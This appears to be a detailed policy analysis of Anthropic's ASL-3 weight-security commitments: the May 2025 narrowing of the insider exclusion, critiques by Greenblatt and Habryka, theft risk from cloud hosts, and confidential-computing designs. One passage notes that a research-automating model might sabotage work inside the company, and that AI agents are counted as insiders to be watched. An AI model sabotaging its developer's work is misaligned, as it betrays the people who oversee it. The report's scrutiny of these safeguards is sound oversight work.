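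| Part of the standard | Evidence Anthropic published | What an outsider still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal: "highly protected" against most attackers | The decision to activate | What the company took the phrase to mean, and what result would have counted as failure |
| Threat modelling | Lists of attackers and attack routes, outside consultation, simulated attacks | Which risks ranked highest, and which list of excluded attackers the testers used |
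| Access controls | Two-party control, hardware keys, restricted storage, office security | How many people and programs can reach the weights, and how many exceptions exist |
| Lifecycle security | Approved software only, package checks, signed code changes | What share of devices and code the rules cover |
| Monitoring | Central logs, automatic alerts, decoys | How long simulated intruders went unnoticed |
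| Resourcing | 5.2% of employees | The headcount, and which jobs counted |
| Existing guidance | Four certifications, use of recognised security frameworks | Which systems the certificates cover, and how far Anthropic follows RAND's advice on weights |
| Audits | Outside audits of the initial design, plans for more | The auditors, their findings, and whether the controls worked when sampled |
| Third-party environments | A list of controls that partners must have | Whether each partner has them |

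## Deciding which insiders the standard covers

Although the policy and the activation report differ on outside attackers, both exclude employees with access to the systems that handle the weights from the threats the ASL-3 Security Standard covers. Anthropic introduced this exclusion by rewriting one footnote on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the standard. It calls the change "a minor revision" on its policy page.

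Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed upload limits for data centres the year before, published a critique on 23 May, the day after the activation. He accused Anthropic of quietly lowering its standard at the last minute to meet it.

### The footnote in three versions

Versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 of the policy all list "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, with a footnote that limits the promise. Anthropic kept the version 2.0 footnote word for word in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, and replaced it six weeks later in version 2.2.

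| Part of the footnote | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 2.1 (March 2025) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Anthropic undertakes to reduce | "most insider risk" | Same | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Same | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | No definition | Same | Has standing access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access |
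| Later improvements | Part of preparing for ASL-4 | Same | Part of preparing for "higher security levels" |

The old wording excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, while the new wording excludes any insider who is either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

The part about states changed little in practice. The main text of all three versions already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic, for example through "insider compromise". An employee working for a foreign intelligence service was therefore largely out of scope before May 2025. The important change concerns employees acting without state backing, such as an engineer who wants to sell the weights or publish them out of conviction.

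Version 2.2 uses "sophisticated" to describe an insider's access rather than their skill. A new graduate on a research team who can request access to the weights is a sophisticated insider, while a former professional hacker in Anthropic's sales department without that access is a basic one.

The new definitions also overlap. A basic insider is someone who "does not have" standing or temporary access, while a sophisticated insider includes anyone who "can request" it. A researcher who has no access today but could ask for it fits both. Anthropic presumably meant to exclude her, since its changelog describes the update as widening the exclusion, but the definitions should have made this clear.

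The old footnote was vague in a different way, because "most insider risk" has no obvious measure. The risk of theft is concentrated among employees with access to the weights. If they were only a tenth of the staff, a company could claim to have dealt with most of its insiders by stopping the other nine-tenths, but that would be a strained reading. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the earlier policy had "explicitly excluded" only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. The word "explicitly" leaves room to argue that the old text also tolerated some other gaps.

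Anthropic did not adjust the rest of the document to match. The executive summary of version 2.2 still describes the goal as being highly protected against "non-state attackers" trying to steal weights. An engineer who steals weights for money is a non-state attacker, so someone who read only the summary would think the standard covered her.

### Four people at the boundary

Suppose that four people each try to steal the weights, and that none of them works for a state.

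| Person | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter with a company laptop and no access to systems that process weights | In scope | In scope, as a basic insider |
| A researcher who can request temporary access | In scope | Out of scope |
| An engineer with standing access | In scope | Out of scope |
| An outside criminal using the researcher's stolen account | In scope | In scope, as a criminal hacker |

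After the change, the standard still covers the recruiter but no longer covers the researcher or the engineer, who would have less trouble stealing the weights.

The excluded group includes the people who request access to the weights, though two-party control still requires them to get a colleague's approval. Anthropic also still expects to minimise and monitor access to the weights, and the ASL-2 baseline still calls for an insider risk programme that ties access to job roles. But Anthropic no longer has to show that these measures would stop a researcher from stealing the weights.

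The choice of which insiders to cover affects how Anthropic can test its compliance. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included simulating attacks by insiders. If a tester acting as a researcher had copied the weights in April 2025, the result would have been evidence that Anthropic fell short of the ASL-3 standard, whereas in June it would have been a useful warning with no bearing on compliance.

Greenblatt also argued that one of the easiest ways for security-minded employees to judge the company's defences is to ask how they would steal the weights themselves. An engineer who found an easy route could report it as a possible breach of the policy under the old text, but under the new text it shows a breach only if a recruiter or an outsider could use it too.

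The standard still covers a criminal who steals an insider's account, because the footnote concerns risk "from an insider" and the thief is an outsider. Criminal groups typically hack an insider and use that person's access, so Greenblatt doubted that, if the exclusion applied to a large share of technical staff, Anthropic could be highly protected against organised crime without also meeting the old standard.

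Stopping a researcher who steals the weights overlaps with stopping a criminal who uses her stolen password, but the researcher is harder to stop. She has her own security key and an approved laptop, knows which requests look normal, and can give a convincing answer when the approver calls to ask what she is doing. A criminal with her password has none of these advantages. A control that stops the researcher would therefore probably stop most of the criminals too, but Anthropic could stop nearly every thief who uses a stolen account and still lose the weights to the researcher.

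Bribery is harder to classify. If a rival company's espionage team pays the researcher to copy the weights, the team is in scope but the researcher is not. The old text clearly covered this case. Anthropic could say that the new text excludes the researcher only when she acts for herself, or that it excludes anything she might do.

### Theft compared with jailbreaks

In the version 2.2 changelog, Anthropic explained the change by saying that the dangers behind the CBRN-3 threshold involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

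The claim about likelihood is convincing. Someone who posts a working jailbreak online gives it to every customer at once, and none of them needs special hardware. According to Anthropic's account of its deployment safeguards, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak when the company first made its ASL-3 commitments. Greenblatt conceded that he was "somewhat sympathetic" to the view that security matters little for a model at the CBRN-3 threshold, and he thought the case for the new rule was defensible at that threshold.

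Likelihood is only half of the comparison, because a theft lasts longer. In its deployment report, Anthropic estimated that it could often fix a jailbreak within one to ten days, whereas it has no way to repair a stolen copy. Suppose one serious jailbreak a year stays open for ten days. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals and publishes the weights, and that the stolen model remains dangerous for three years before better free models overtake it. The expected exposure is:

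- **Jailbreak:** 1 × 10 days = 10 days a year
- **Theft:** 0.01 × 1,095 days ≈ 11 days a year

In this invented case, theft is a hundred times less likely than a jailbreak but contributes about as much exposure. If the chance of theft were 0.1%, Anthropic's argument would hold comfortably. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of either probability.

A stolen model may also be more useful to an attacker than a jailbroken one. Testers had tried to jailbreak a model guarded by Anthropic's early classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic compared the answers that earned a passing score with those of a model trained to help with anything, which is roughly what a thief would have after fine-tuning away the refusals. The unguarded model scored higher on seven of the eight questions. On one of them it averaged 9.6 points, against 6.0 for the jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledged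 that the comparison exaggerates the difference, because testers moved on as soon as they had a passing score, but it still suggests that a jailbreak is an imperfect substitute for the weights.

The argument is also partly circular. In the same report, Anthropic listed theft of the weights among the other ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model, and judged these unlikely "in light of our safeguards", which include the security controls. If theft is unlikely partly because the company restrains its engineers, the low risk of theft is a weak reason to stop promising to restrain them. Better classifiers weaken the argument further, because each jailbreak they prevent makes theft a larger share of the remaining danger.

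### How many people can steal a model

Whether the small number of employees limits the risk depends on what the thief wants. If an employee takes the weights to build a weapon himself, the number of employees limits the number of attackers, and a few hundred technical staff add little to the number of potential terrorists worldwide. If he publishes the weights, one thief is enough to create the large number of users that Anthropic fears.

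Greenblatt worried about this kind of spread. Greenblatt's forecast is that people will steal models for reasons unrelated to weapons as the models become more valuable. A model stolen for commercial reasons could still reach many people, while methods for getting more capability out of it keep improving. The documents neither prove nor refute this forecast, but it fits Anthropic's practice of leaving a margin in its tests for a model that someone steals and then improves.

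The size of the excluded group matters in this case. If N people can each steal the weights, and each has a chance p of doing so successfully in a year, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at one in a thousand, the chance is about 5% for 50 people, 10% for 100 and 39% for 500. With p at one in ten thousand, it is about 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The formula assumes that people act independently. Nobody knows the value of p, though vetting and two-party control both reduce it. But a group of 500 is clearly a greater risk than a group of 50.

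Anthropic has not said how large the group is. Greenblatt complained about this first, because Anthropic also left "systems that process model weights" undefined. He guessed that the phrase covers anyone who can work with the weights in any way other than through a tightly restricted interface that the company is very confident is secure. If so, a high fraction of technical employees might be out of scope. His guess does not establish that the fraction is high, but without a figure or a definition, nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's description of the number as "relatively small".

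In November 2025, Habryka wrote in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* that he and the people he consulted had expected the exclusion to cover about 50 to 100 people. He thought one broad reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000, including people who work for cloud providers rather than Anthropic.

RAND's report on securing model weights, quoted by a commenter on Habryka's post, lists reducing the risk from insiders such as company employees as "a key goal" of its third security level. That level is comparable to ASL-3, although RAND numbers its levels separately from Anthropic's. Anthropic had committed to follow the report only where appropriate, so the new footnote didn't break that commitment, but it did move Anthropic away from advice it had cited.

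### Models that automate research

Anthropic argued in the changelog that the main danger at AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, is sabotage by the model inside the company. Such sabotage generally does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

The policy's structure makes it hard to accept that theft matters little at AI R&D-4. Anthropic requires a standard against theft at that threshold, even though it deals with sabotage separately, through a written argument about models pursuing their own aims.

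In October 2024, Anthropic had given a different reason, writing that a model with this ability could "greatly increase the pace of AI development" and lead to rapid, unpredictable advances. Someone who stole the model could cause the same acceleration elsewhere. Anthropic removed this explanation from its table of thresholds in March 2025, when it split the threshold in two, and did not explain in the May changelog why the concern no longer applied to theft.

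Greenblatt's objection follows the 2024 reasoning. A model able to do an entry-level researcher's work would also be fast and cheap, and better than people at some narrow tasks. He guessed that such a model would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a model that speeds up Anthropic's research would presumably do the same for a less careful or hostile developer that obtained it.

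Sabotage may even be a reason for stronger controls on people with access. An AI agent that works through an engineer's account has the engineer's permissions, so a rule that stops her from acting alone also restrains the agent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) counts AI systems as insiders in its plan to watch for concerning behaviour. It also recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers guard against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers do not.

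Greenblatt also argued that the standard has to be judged by the strongest model it might cover. ASL-3 security applies once a model reaches CBRN-3 or AI R&D-4 and continues until a model needs ASL-4. For AI research, a model needs ASL-4 when AI compresses two years of progress into one. He thought this might not happen until AI was speeding up research about fivefold, and that Anthropic might notice late because such effects are hard to measure. In his view, AI R&D-4 should trigger ASL-4 security directly.

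The policy's text supports his point about the range, though his fivefold figure is an estimate. Anthropic justified the exclusion by describing the dangers at the bottom of the range, where a model has barely reached a threshold. But under version 2.2, a researcher who could request the weights would remain out of scope for every model up to the next threshold, including one that had almost reached it. Anthropic could add an intermediate threshold when it next reviewed the list, but nothing required it to bring insiders back into scope.

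This is the strongest of Greenblatt's objections to the new text, because it doesn't depend on how many employees are out of scope or how tempted they are. The objection had no immediate effect, since AI R&D-4 played no part in the activation.

### Whether Anthropic met the old rule

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had breached its policy before it changed the footnote. The policy required ASL-3 security once the company determined that it could not show Claude Opus 4 was safely below CBRN-3. Until 14 May, ASL-3 security included protecting the weights from researchers and engineers who had access to them. If Anthropic made its determination before then, it had to meet the old rule or use a stopgap. Greenblatt asked why the company would have changed the rule if its controls already satisfied it.

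The documents show that the old rule covered more employees than the new one, and that Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4. They also give the dates of the change and the activation. They do not show when the company made its determination, which controls on insiders were working at the time, or what prompted the change, so the claim that Anthropic breached the old rule is an inference.

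Greenblatt himself listed ways Anthropic could have complied. It might have met the old rule with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, such as deleting every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the new rule took effect. The policy allowed such stopgaps, but they would have been disruptive because staff were still testing the model in the weeks before its release. Anthropic did not report using one.

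Another possibility was that a late security assessment had exposed a weakness and Anthropic had put temporary protections in place until it changed the rule. Greenblatt thought that making compliance depend on a last-minute check would be bad.

He also considered whether Anthropic had decided only after 14 May, within eight days of the release, that it could not rule out CBRN-3. He hoped not, and wrote that delaying tests until a weaker rule was in force would be especially bad. Anthropic could have decided that late without deliberately delaying tests, because the policy allowed about a month for a full round of testing and the decision that followed.

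The activation report offers some support for this defence, because Anthropic had chosen to prepare ASL-3 protections before it knew whether its next model needed them. Voluntary preparation would not by itself have put the old rule into force for Opus 4. On the day of the release, Anthropic still said it had "not yet determined" whether the model required ASL-3, but the policy required ASL-3 as long as that doubt was unresolved.

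The timing is also harder to explain because Anthropic was probably already preparing to apply ASL-3 to its next model when it reissued the old footnote unchanged on 31 March. Either it still expected to meet the old rule, or nobody had yet looked closely at what the rule required.

The second explanation is plausible. To write a Safeguards Report, someone has to decide what "most insider risk" means, and people may not discover that they disagree until they try. The best evidence is Holden Karnofsky's 2026 account of such a disagreement over employees with authorised access, in which he called the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available.

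His account makes it likely that Anthropic's controls in May 2025 would not have met the old footnote, read strictly. It doesn't prove a breach, because the company may have made its determination after 14 May or used a stopgap it never disclosed. His account also suggests that the motive for the change was honest, but the text and date would have been the same if Anthropic had made the change for convenience.

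Stronger protection would have slowed research. One example given in the discussion of Greenblatt's critique was a rule that a randomly chosen colleague must inspect all the code and commands a researcher runs whenever she works with the weights in more than a basic way. Another was cutting the office and data centre off from the internet. A company could reasonably decide that such measures were excessive for Opus 4. Greenblatt did not think the model was very dangerous either. He guessed, without showing how he got the number, that current models with no safeguards would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, and he wrote that a short period of weaker security for Opus 4 was not a big deal. He would still have worried if the company had broken its own rules without reporting it, because outsiders will depend on the same company to follow its rules when the stakes are higher.

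### Changing a rule just before it applies

A commenter on another copy of the critique defended late changes in principle. The commenter argued that when a risk is poorly understood in advance, people may learn more about it closer to the time and could rationally conclude that a lower standard is enough. The commenter accepted that outsiders would struggle to tell this from biased judgement, and saw that as a reason to prefer something other than voluntary policies.

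Greenblatt replied that companies publish safety policies partly so that others can criticise them in time to make a difference. If a company weakens a rule just as it begins to apply, nobody has time to understand the change and object. He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes do this, but thought it should then give a good explanation, and Anthropic had not explained the timing. The commenter was fairly sympathetic and suggested having even a short public comment period before changes take effect.

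Anthropic had to publish each new version of its policy before it took effect, but its rules set no minimum notice period. The suggested 30 days' notice would have required the company either to announce the narrower rule by late April or to activate the standard under the old one.

Saying that Anthropic made the change "quietly" is only partly fair. Greenblatt himself praised Anthropic for keeping a public log of its changes and explaining them, and he thought most other AI companies had worse safety policies. Anthropic also published a marked-up copy showing exactly what it had altered, which let critics respond within days. But a reader who saw only "minor revision" on the policy page would have had little reason to open the marked-up copy.

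### What Anthropic's staff have said since

Anthropic employees returned to the footnote in November 2025, in the discussion of Habryka's post. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, and a colleague whom Habryka calls Holden, apparently Karnofsky, cited the May change to argue that the standard did not cover a kind of theft Habryka had described. Neither explained why Anthropic had made the change eight days before the activation.

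The colleague offered a new reason for the exclusion. He considered people with authorised access a natural category, because they are all hard to defend against for similar reasons. He also thought extra protection against them would bring limited benefits, since Anthropic already has selfish reasons to vet them and keep their number small. Anthropic does have such reasons, because a theft would cost it a valuable trade secret. But that loss would not include the harm that strangers might do with the model, and preventing that harm is largely why the policy exists.

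He added that at this level of ability he was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups, and that Anthropic needed security that "screens off most opportunistic attackers". This is very close to Anthropic's description of the ASL-2 Security Standard, the baseline it had just moved up from. This was a personal view in a comment thread, but it suggests that at least one person close to the policy thought the danger called for less security than even the narrowed ASL-3 standard required.

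The employee had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and wrote that he was "not sure (even after asking around)" why the text refers to access to systems that process them. The two phrases can cover different people, because a technician may be able to log in to a server that runs Claude without having permission to open the weight files. Taken literally, the footnote puts this technician out of scope, but on the employee's reading Anthropic still has to be able to stop the technician from stealing the weights.

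The employee said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Until then, under Anthropic's rules for unintended ambiguities, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would decide what the text meant. Outsiders can't tell which reading the two used when they approved the company's security in May 2025.

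## Applying the standard to cloud providers

Many of the servers that run Claude belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a technician who can log in to one may not work for Anthropic. In November 2025 this led to a public dispute over whether Anthropic had promised, and was able, to protect its weights from the companies that host them.

### Why other companies hold the weights

Anthropic rents computing power from several companies, which by September 2026 included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Many businesses also buy Claude through a cloud company's platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, and the model then runs on that company's machines.

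Encryption can protect the weights on a disk or in transit, but protecting them while the model is running is much harder. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that producing a reply requires full access to the weights, because the chips use them directly in their calculations. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist but are still too slow for large models. A running model's weights are therefore readable somewhere inside a machine that another company owns.

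Taken literally, the ASL-3 Security Standard's criterion on third-party environments requires Anthropic only to document how models on a partner's systems will meet the other criteria. In its activation report, Anthropic went further and wrote that partners "must implement equivalent security controls". Its examples were multi-factor authentication, role-based access, code review by several people, integrity checks, separation between systems, protections against insider threats, audit logs, penetration tests, and approval for model deployments.

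Many of these match controls Anthropic applies to itself. The list omits egress bandwidth limits, though Anthropic may have meant "equivalent" to include them. Such a limit would do little against the host anyway, because the host owns the network.

The other controls have a similar weakness. They can stop an employee who acts against the cloud company's wishes, but they offer much less protection if the company itself wants the weights, because its managers choose the code reviewers, keep the logs and decide who may enter the building.

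### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this weakness the centre of *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same text a month or two earlier. His argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the companies that host its models.
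2. Amazon, Google or Microsoft could field such a team.
3. With a senior executive's backing, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that run Claude.
4. A competent team with that access could probably extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore probably not highly protected against an attacker it listed as in scope, which would breach its policy.

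Habryka supported the third step by pointing out that Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions. He concluded that the weights were in many ordinary data centres that lacked the extra precautions of clouds built for classified government work. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there or entry records that the host could not alter.

Habryka considered whether Anthropic could count the cloud companies among the ten or so excluded non-state groups that can exploit zero-day flaws. He rejected this because the theft would need neither a state's backing nor a zero-day flaw. He also thought that if Amazon and Google qualified, so many others would that the list could not stay at about ten.

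His second objection is better than his first. The exclusion depends on what a group can do, regardless of the method it uses in a particular theft, and Google has a well-known team that finds zero-day flaws. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion also applies to Google, since a company of that size gains little from a model whose main danger is helping novices build weapons. This may be Anthropic's best defence under the policy's wording, but its employees relied on a different one.

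### How likely an attempt is

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. The second figure is for a decision to try, and the attempt might still fail.

Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, thought even this was far too high. In a Twitter exchange that Habryka copied into the discussion, Hodak argued that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft if it were caught would far exceed any gain. Habryka answered that executives under pressure do sometimes commit felonies, and gave Volkswagen's emissions fraud as an example.

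He also described a situation in which theft might pay. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, that stealing Claude raises its chance of having one by ten percentage points, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. As a share of the company's value:

- **Expected gain:** 0.30 × 0.10 = 3%
- **Expected loss:** 0.10 × the fall in value if caught

The theft would break even if getting caught cost Microsoft 30% of its value. If the chance of getting caught were 20%, a 15% fall would be enough to cancel the expected gain. Habryka agreed that the theft looked like a bad bet at the time, but thought this could change within months. His calculation also leaves out prison, which the executives would face personally even if shareholders came out ahead.

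Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon competes with Anthropic and sells rival models through Bedrock, and quoted an analyst who expected Amazon to see Anthropic as "the enemy in many cases". But Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic and would lose money if a theft damaged the company. Rivalry gives a host a reason to want the weights, but that alone doesn't make it likely to order a crime to get them.

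Habryka's conclusion does not depend on the 6%. Anthropic promised protection against certain kinds of attacker and made no exception for those unlikely to try. He argued that it would be strange for a promise to stop corporate espionage teams to exclude the teams at three of the world's largest companies, which have more use for the weights than most companies do. Toyota, for example, would have little use for them.

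### Anthropic's replies

Two Anthropic employees replied. One was Jason Clinton, the deputy security chief, who had spent more than a decade at Google, one of the three hosts. His last job there involved defending against advanced persistent threats, according to IT Revolution's *Jason Clinton*. The other, "Holden", is almost certainly Holden Karnofsky. He had joined Anthropic after cofounding the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

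Clinton wrote that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said the company had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named, and that he would agree it was in violation if it had. He also said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

This answers a charge that Anthropic applied a weaker standard in the cloud, but Habryka's charge was that the standard could not stop the cloud provider itself from taking the weights. He asked Clinton whether Anthropic was confident that none of its hosts could extract them, even with an executive's backing. If the answer was yes, he wrote, Anthropic was in compliance on his main point. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the policy change of 14 May dealt with the concern, and added some comments off the record. This reply was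 about what the standard covers, a different matter from the protection of the weights that Clinton had discussed publicly.

Karnofsky also began with scope, writing that the May change put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He said this was separate from Clinton's point about security at the cloud companies. He doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable.

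Later in the discussion, he narrowed his position. He took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, so he wrote that he considered a partner's employees in scope if they had only physical access to the machines. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

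The later answer is hard to fit with the first. If a technician at Amazon is in scope, a group of technicians acting on an executive's orders should be too. One way to reconcile them is to assume that the executive has authorised access and so counts as a sophisticated insider. Habryka thought this might be what Karnofsky meant, and found it strange that the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind might have authorised access to Claude's weights. Karnofsky replied that Habryka had misread him in several ways. He also said Anthropic would still treat theft by an out-of-scope person as a security incident.

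Habryka also worried about Microsoft, which announced on the day of his post that it would host Claude. He believed its data centres were much less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guessed that many attackers without a state's abilities could now reach the weights. He was not at all confident of this and gave no evidence. If he was right, the argument about insiders would not help Anthropic, because a criminal group that breaks into Microsoft from outside is in scope on every reading of the policy.

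### Who counts as an insider

The first step of Habryka's argument depends on what Anthropic meant by "insider", a word the policy never fully defines. The table compares the readings raised in the discussion.

| Who is a sophisticated insider | Size of the excluded group | What happens to Habryka's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff with access to systems that process weights | 50–100, by Habryka's estimate | The first step holds, because a host's espionage team is in scope |
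| Anyone with such access, including a host's staff and executives | 2,000–3,000, by Habryka's estimate | The first step fails, because the team is out of scope |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights, whoever employs them | No figure, but mostly Anthropic staff, according to Karnofsky | The first step holds for a team whose members lack authorised access |

Karnofsky disputed the larger figure because he did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He thought that most of the people who met his definition were inside Anthropic. Habryka answered that he had been counting people who could reach the machines, with or without permission, because someone stealing the weights would not seek authorisation. The two were counting different groups, so they could both be right.

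The policy's wording supports Habryka's view of who is an insider. Anthropic attached the footnote that excludes sophisticated insiders to the words "internal employees", which would be an odd description of someone who works for Amazon. The policy also lists corporate espionage teams separately and has a separate criterion for partners. Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and reported that none outside Anthropic found the broad reading natural. He was 75% confident that a neutral third party would agree with him.

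He also described an absurd result of the broad reading, under which Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of rival companies in return for a promise not to use them. Anthropic would still comply with its policy because the executives would then count as high-level insiders.

Karnofsky's reading has some support in ordinary security usage. He cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported it. RAND's report on securing weights is less clear. A commenter who searched it found one phrase that seemed to include non-employees, but almost every other passage on insider threats mentioned only employees. Anthropic's own list of controls for partners includes "insider threat protections", which shows that the company considers a host's staff insiders of the host, but it doesn't follow that they are also insiders of Anthropic.

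### Whether hardware can keep the owner out

The fourth step of the argument is a technical claim. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer hardware meant to hide a customer's data from the company that owns the machine. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, worked with Anthropic on a design for using such hardware with AI models. They published it in June 2025, the month after Anthropic activated ASL-3.

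In this design, the developer encrypts the weights before storing them in the cloud and keeps the key in a separate system. The cloud server starts a sealed environment whose memory even the server's operating system can't read. The hardware then signs a statement identifying the software inside. The key system checks this statement and releases the key only if the developer approved that version of the software. The weights become readable only inside the sealed environment. The protection must also cover the AI chips, which are separate from the main processor and do most of the calculation.

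The design makes theft by the host much harder, but the developer still has to trust the host in some respects. Keeping the key in the host's own key service is the most convenient option, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the host could then get around the rules and decrypt the weights itself. The developer also relies on the host to guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware that signs the statements. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list attacks that use physical access as a remaining risk.

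The *Security Model* of Cohere, another AI developer, similarly lists attacks that need "deep physical access to the hardware" as a risk Cohere has not fully eliminated in its own system. This supports Habryka's claim that a sufficiently determined host might succeed, but it doesn't show that the attack would be easy.

A commenter other than Clinton or Karnofsky argued that Habryka had confused physical access to a machine with the ability to read its data. The commenter cited Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed so that no Amazon employee, whatever their privileges, can reach a customer's data. The restrictions are built into the hardware, so a manager can't simply waive them. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. The commenter considered Amazon typical of competent cloud companies.

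Habryka accepted that nobody could simply walk up and take the weights, but he pointed to a long history of successful attacks by people with unlimited access to the hardware, and thought data centres could not yet withstand them. He guessed that a "mildly sophisticated" team with such access to a typical rack running Claude could get the weights. He took Anthropic's work with Pattern Labs as a sign that Anthropic agreed, because most measures in their design were not yet standard practice.

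That inference is weaker than he suggests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote a design guide and did not assess the data centres that Anthropic uses. They tied the strictest measures to RAND's two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. A company could want those measures for future models without thinking that its current protections failed to meet ASL-3.

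The Nitro argument has gaps too. A review that finds no way for Amazon's operators to reach customer data is good evidence that a rogue employee could not reach it. It is weaker evidence that Amazon as a whole could not, because Amazon designs the system and could in principle alter the design or tamper with a machine. The commenter also gave no evidence about how Anthropic had set up its own servers, and a finding about Amazon is of little use in judging Google or Microsoft.

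In a separate exchange, in which neither side had test results, a critic told Habryka that he had not examined the other controls cloud companies use to make up for imperfect hardware. The critic added that these companies also run top-secret systems for the US government, so they presumably know how to deal with insiders. Habryka answered that Claude also ran in ordinary data centres, where he thought a senior executive could get past those controls.

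### What would settle the dispute

The discussion ended without agreement. The table lists the steps of the argument again, with the evidence that could resolve each.

| Step | Where the dispute stands | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A host's espionage team is in scope | Habryka and Karnofsky read "insider" differently, and neither Anthropic employee invoked the exclusion of about ten well-resourced groups | A definition in the policy that says whether it covers hosts' staff and executives |
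| A host could field a capable team | Habryka put this at about 50%, and Karnofsky doubted that such teams exist | Internal records of the three companies, which outsiders are unlikely to see |
| An executive's backing gives the team physical access | Habryka thought the access would be almost unlimited, while a critic pointed to other controls | Anthropic's contracts with its hosts, and an audit of whether the host can change entry records without Anthropic noticing |
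| Physical access yields the weights | Habryka thought it probably would, and a commenter cited Nitro against him | An authorised test in which independent experts try to extract dummy weights from a machine set up like those that run Claude |
| Anthropic is in breach | Habryka thought it probably was, while Clinton and Karnofsky disagreed | The first, third and fourth answers together, checked against Anthropic's documentation on third-party environments |

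The test with dummy weights would be the most informative, and Anthropic would need to repeat it for each host. If the testers could not extract the weights, Habryka's argument would fail whatever "insider" means. If they succeeded, whether Anthropic had broken its policy or only left a known risk out of it would depend on the policy's wording. Without such a test, Habryka's "probably" is stronger than the public evidence supports, because it depends on his own estimate of how hard the extraction would be. Anthropic's assurance has the same problem, since Clinton gave no details and Karnofsky said he did not know them all.

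The documentation the criterion requires should already exist. It should show whether Anthropic considered theft by a cloud provider, as opposed to theft from one, when it approved its safeguards. An outside auditor could read it and publish an opinion without revealing the terms of any partnership.

The wording would be the easiest part to fix. Habryka suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for major computing providers or, failing that, replace or at least define the word "insider". Karnofsky, who had said he would push for clearer wording, later led the rewrite he describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Habryka did not think hosting Claude with these companies was especially reckless, and he called it "a fine call" to leave theft by major American competitors out of scope, provided the policy said so clearly.

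## Keeping the standard in force after activation

The policy rewrite that Karnofsky led took effect on 24 February 2026, nine months after activation. Anthropic removed the definitions of insiders, the list of attackers and the four criteria for ASL-3 security from the policy, instead of clarifying the word "insider" as Habryka had asked.

A security standard needs upkeep even when its text doesn't change. Staff switch off a control to meet a deadline and forget to switch it back on, new data centres open with weaker settings, and attackers learn new methods. Someone has to check regularly that the argument for approving the safeguards still holds, end exceptions, and retest the controls. Any revised policy also has to keep the requirement to do this work.

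### The yearly re-approval

Under version 2.2, approval of the ASL-3 safeguards lasted at most a year, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have had to approve them again by about 22 May 2026. The log on Anthropic's policy page records no re-approval up to 26 May, but the company probably no longer needed one, because version 3.0 had dropped the yearly review three months earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, says that version 3 governs every model the report covers, including those released under older versions.

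Risk Reports have replaced the old Safeguards Reports. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, and the same two officers approve each one, so they consider weight security at least twice as often as before. However, they now decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, whereas under version 2.2 they decided whether the company's security met the standard. The new test is easier to meet because an assessment can be adequate even if the security it describes is mediocre.

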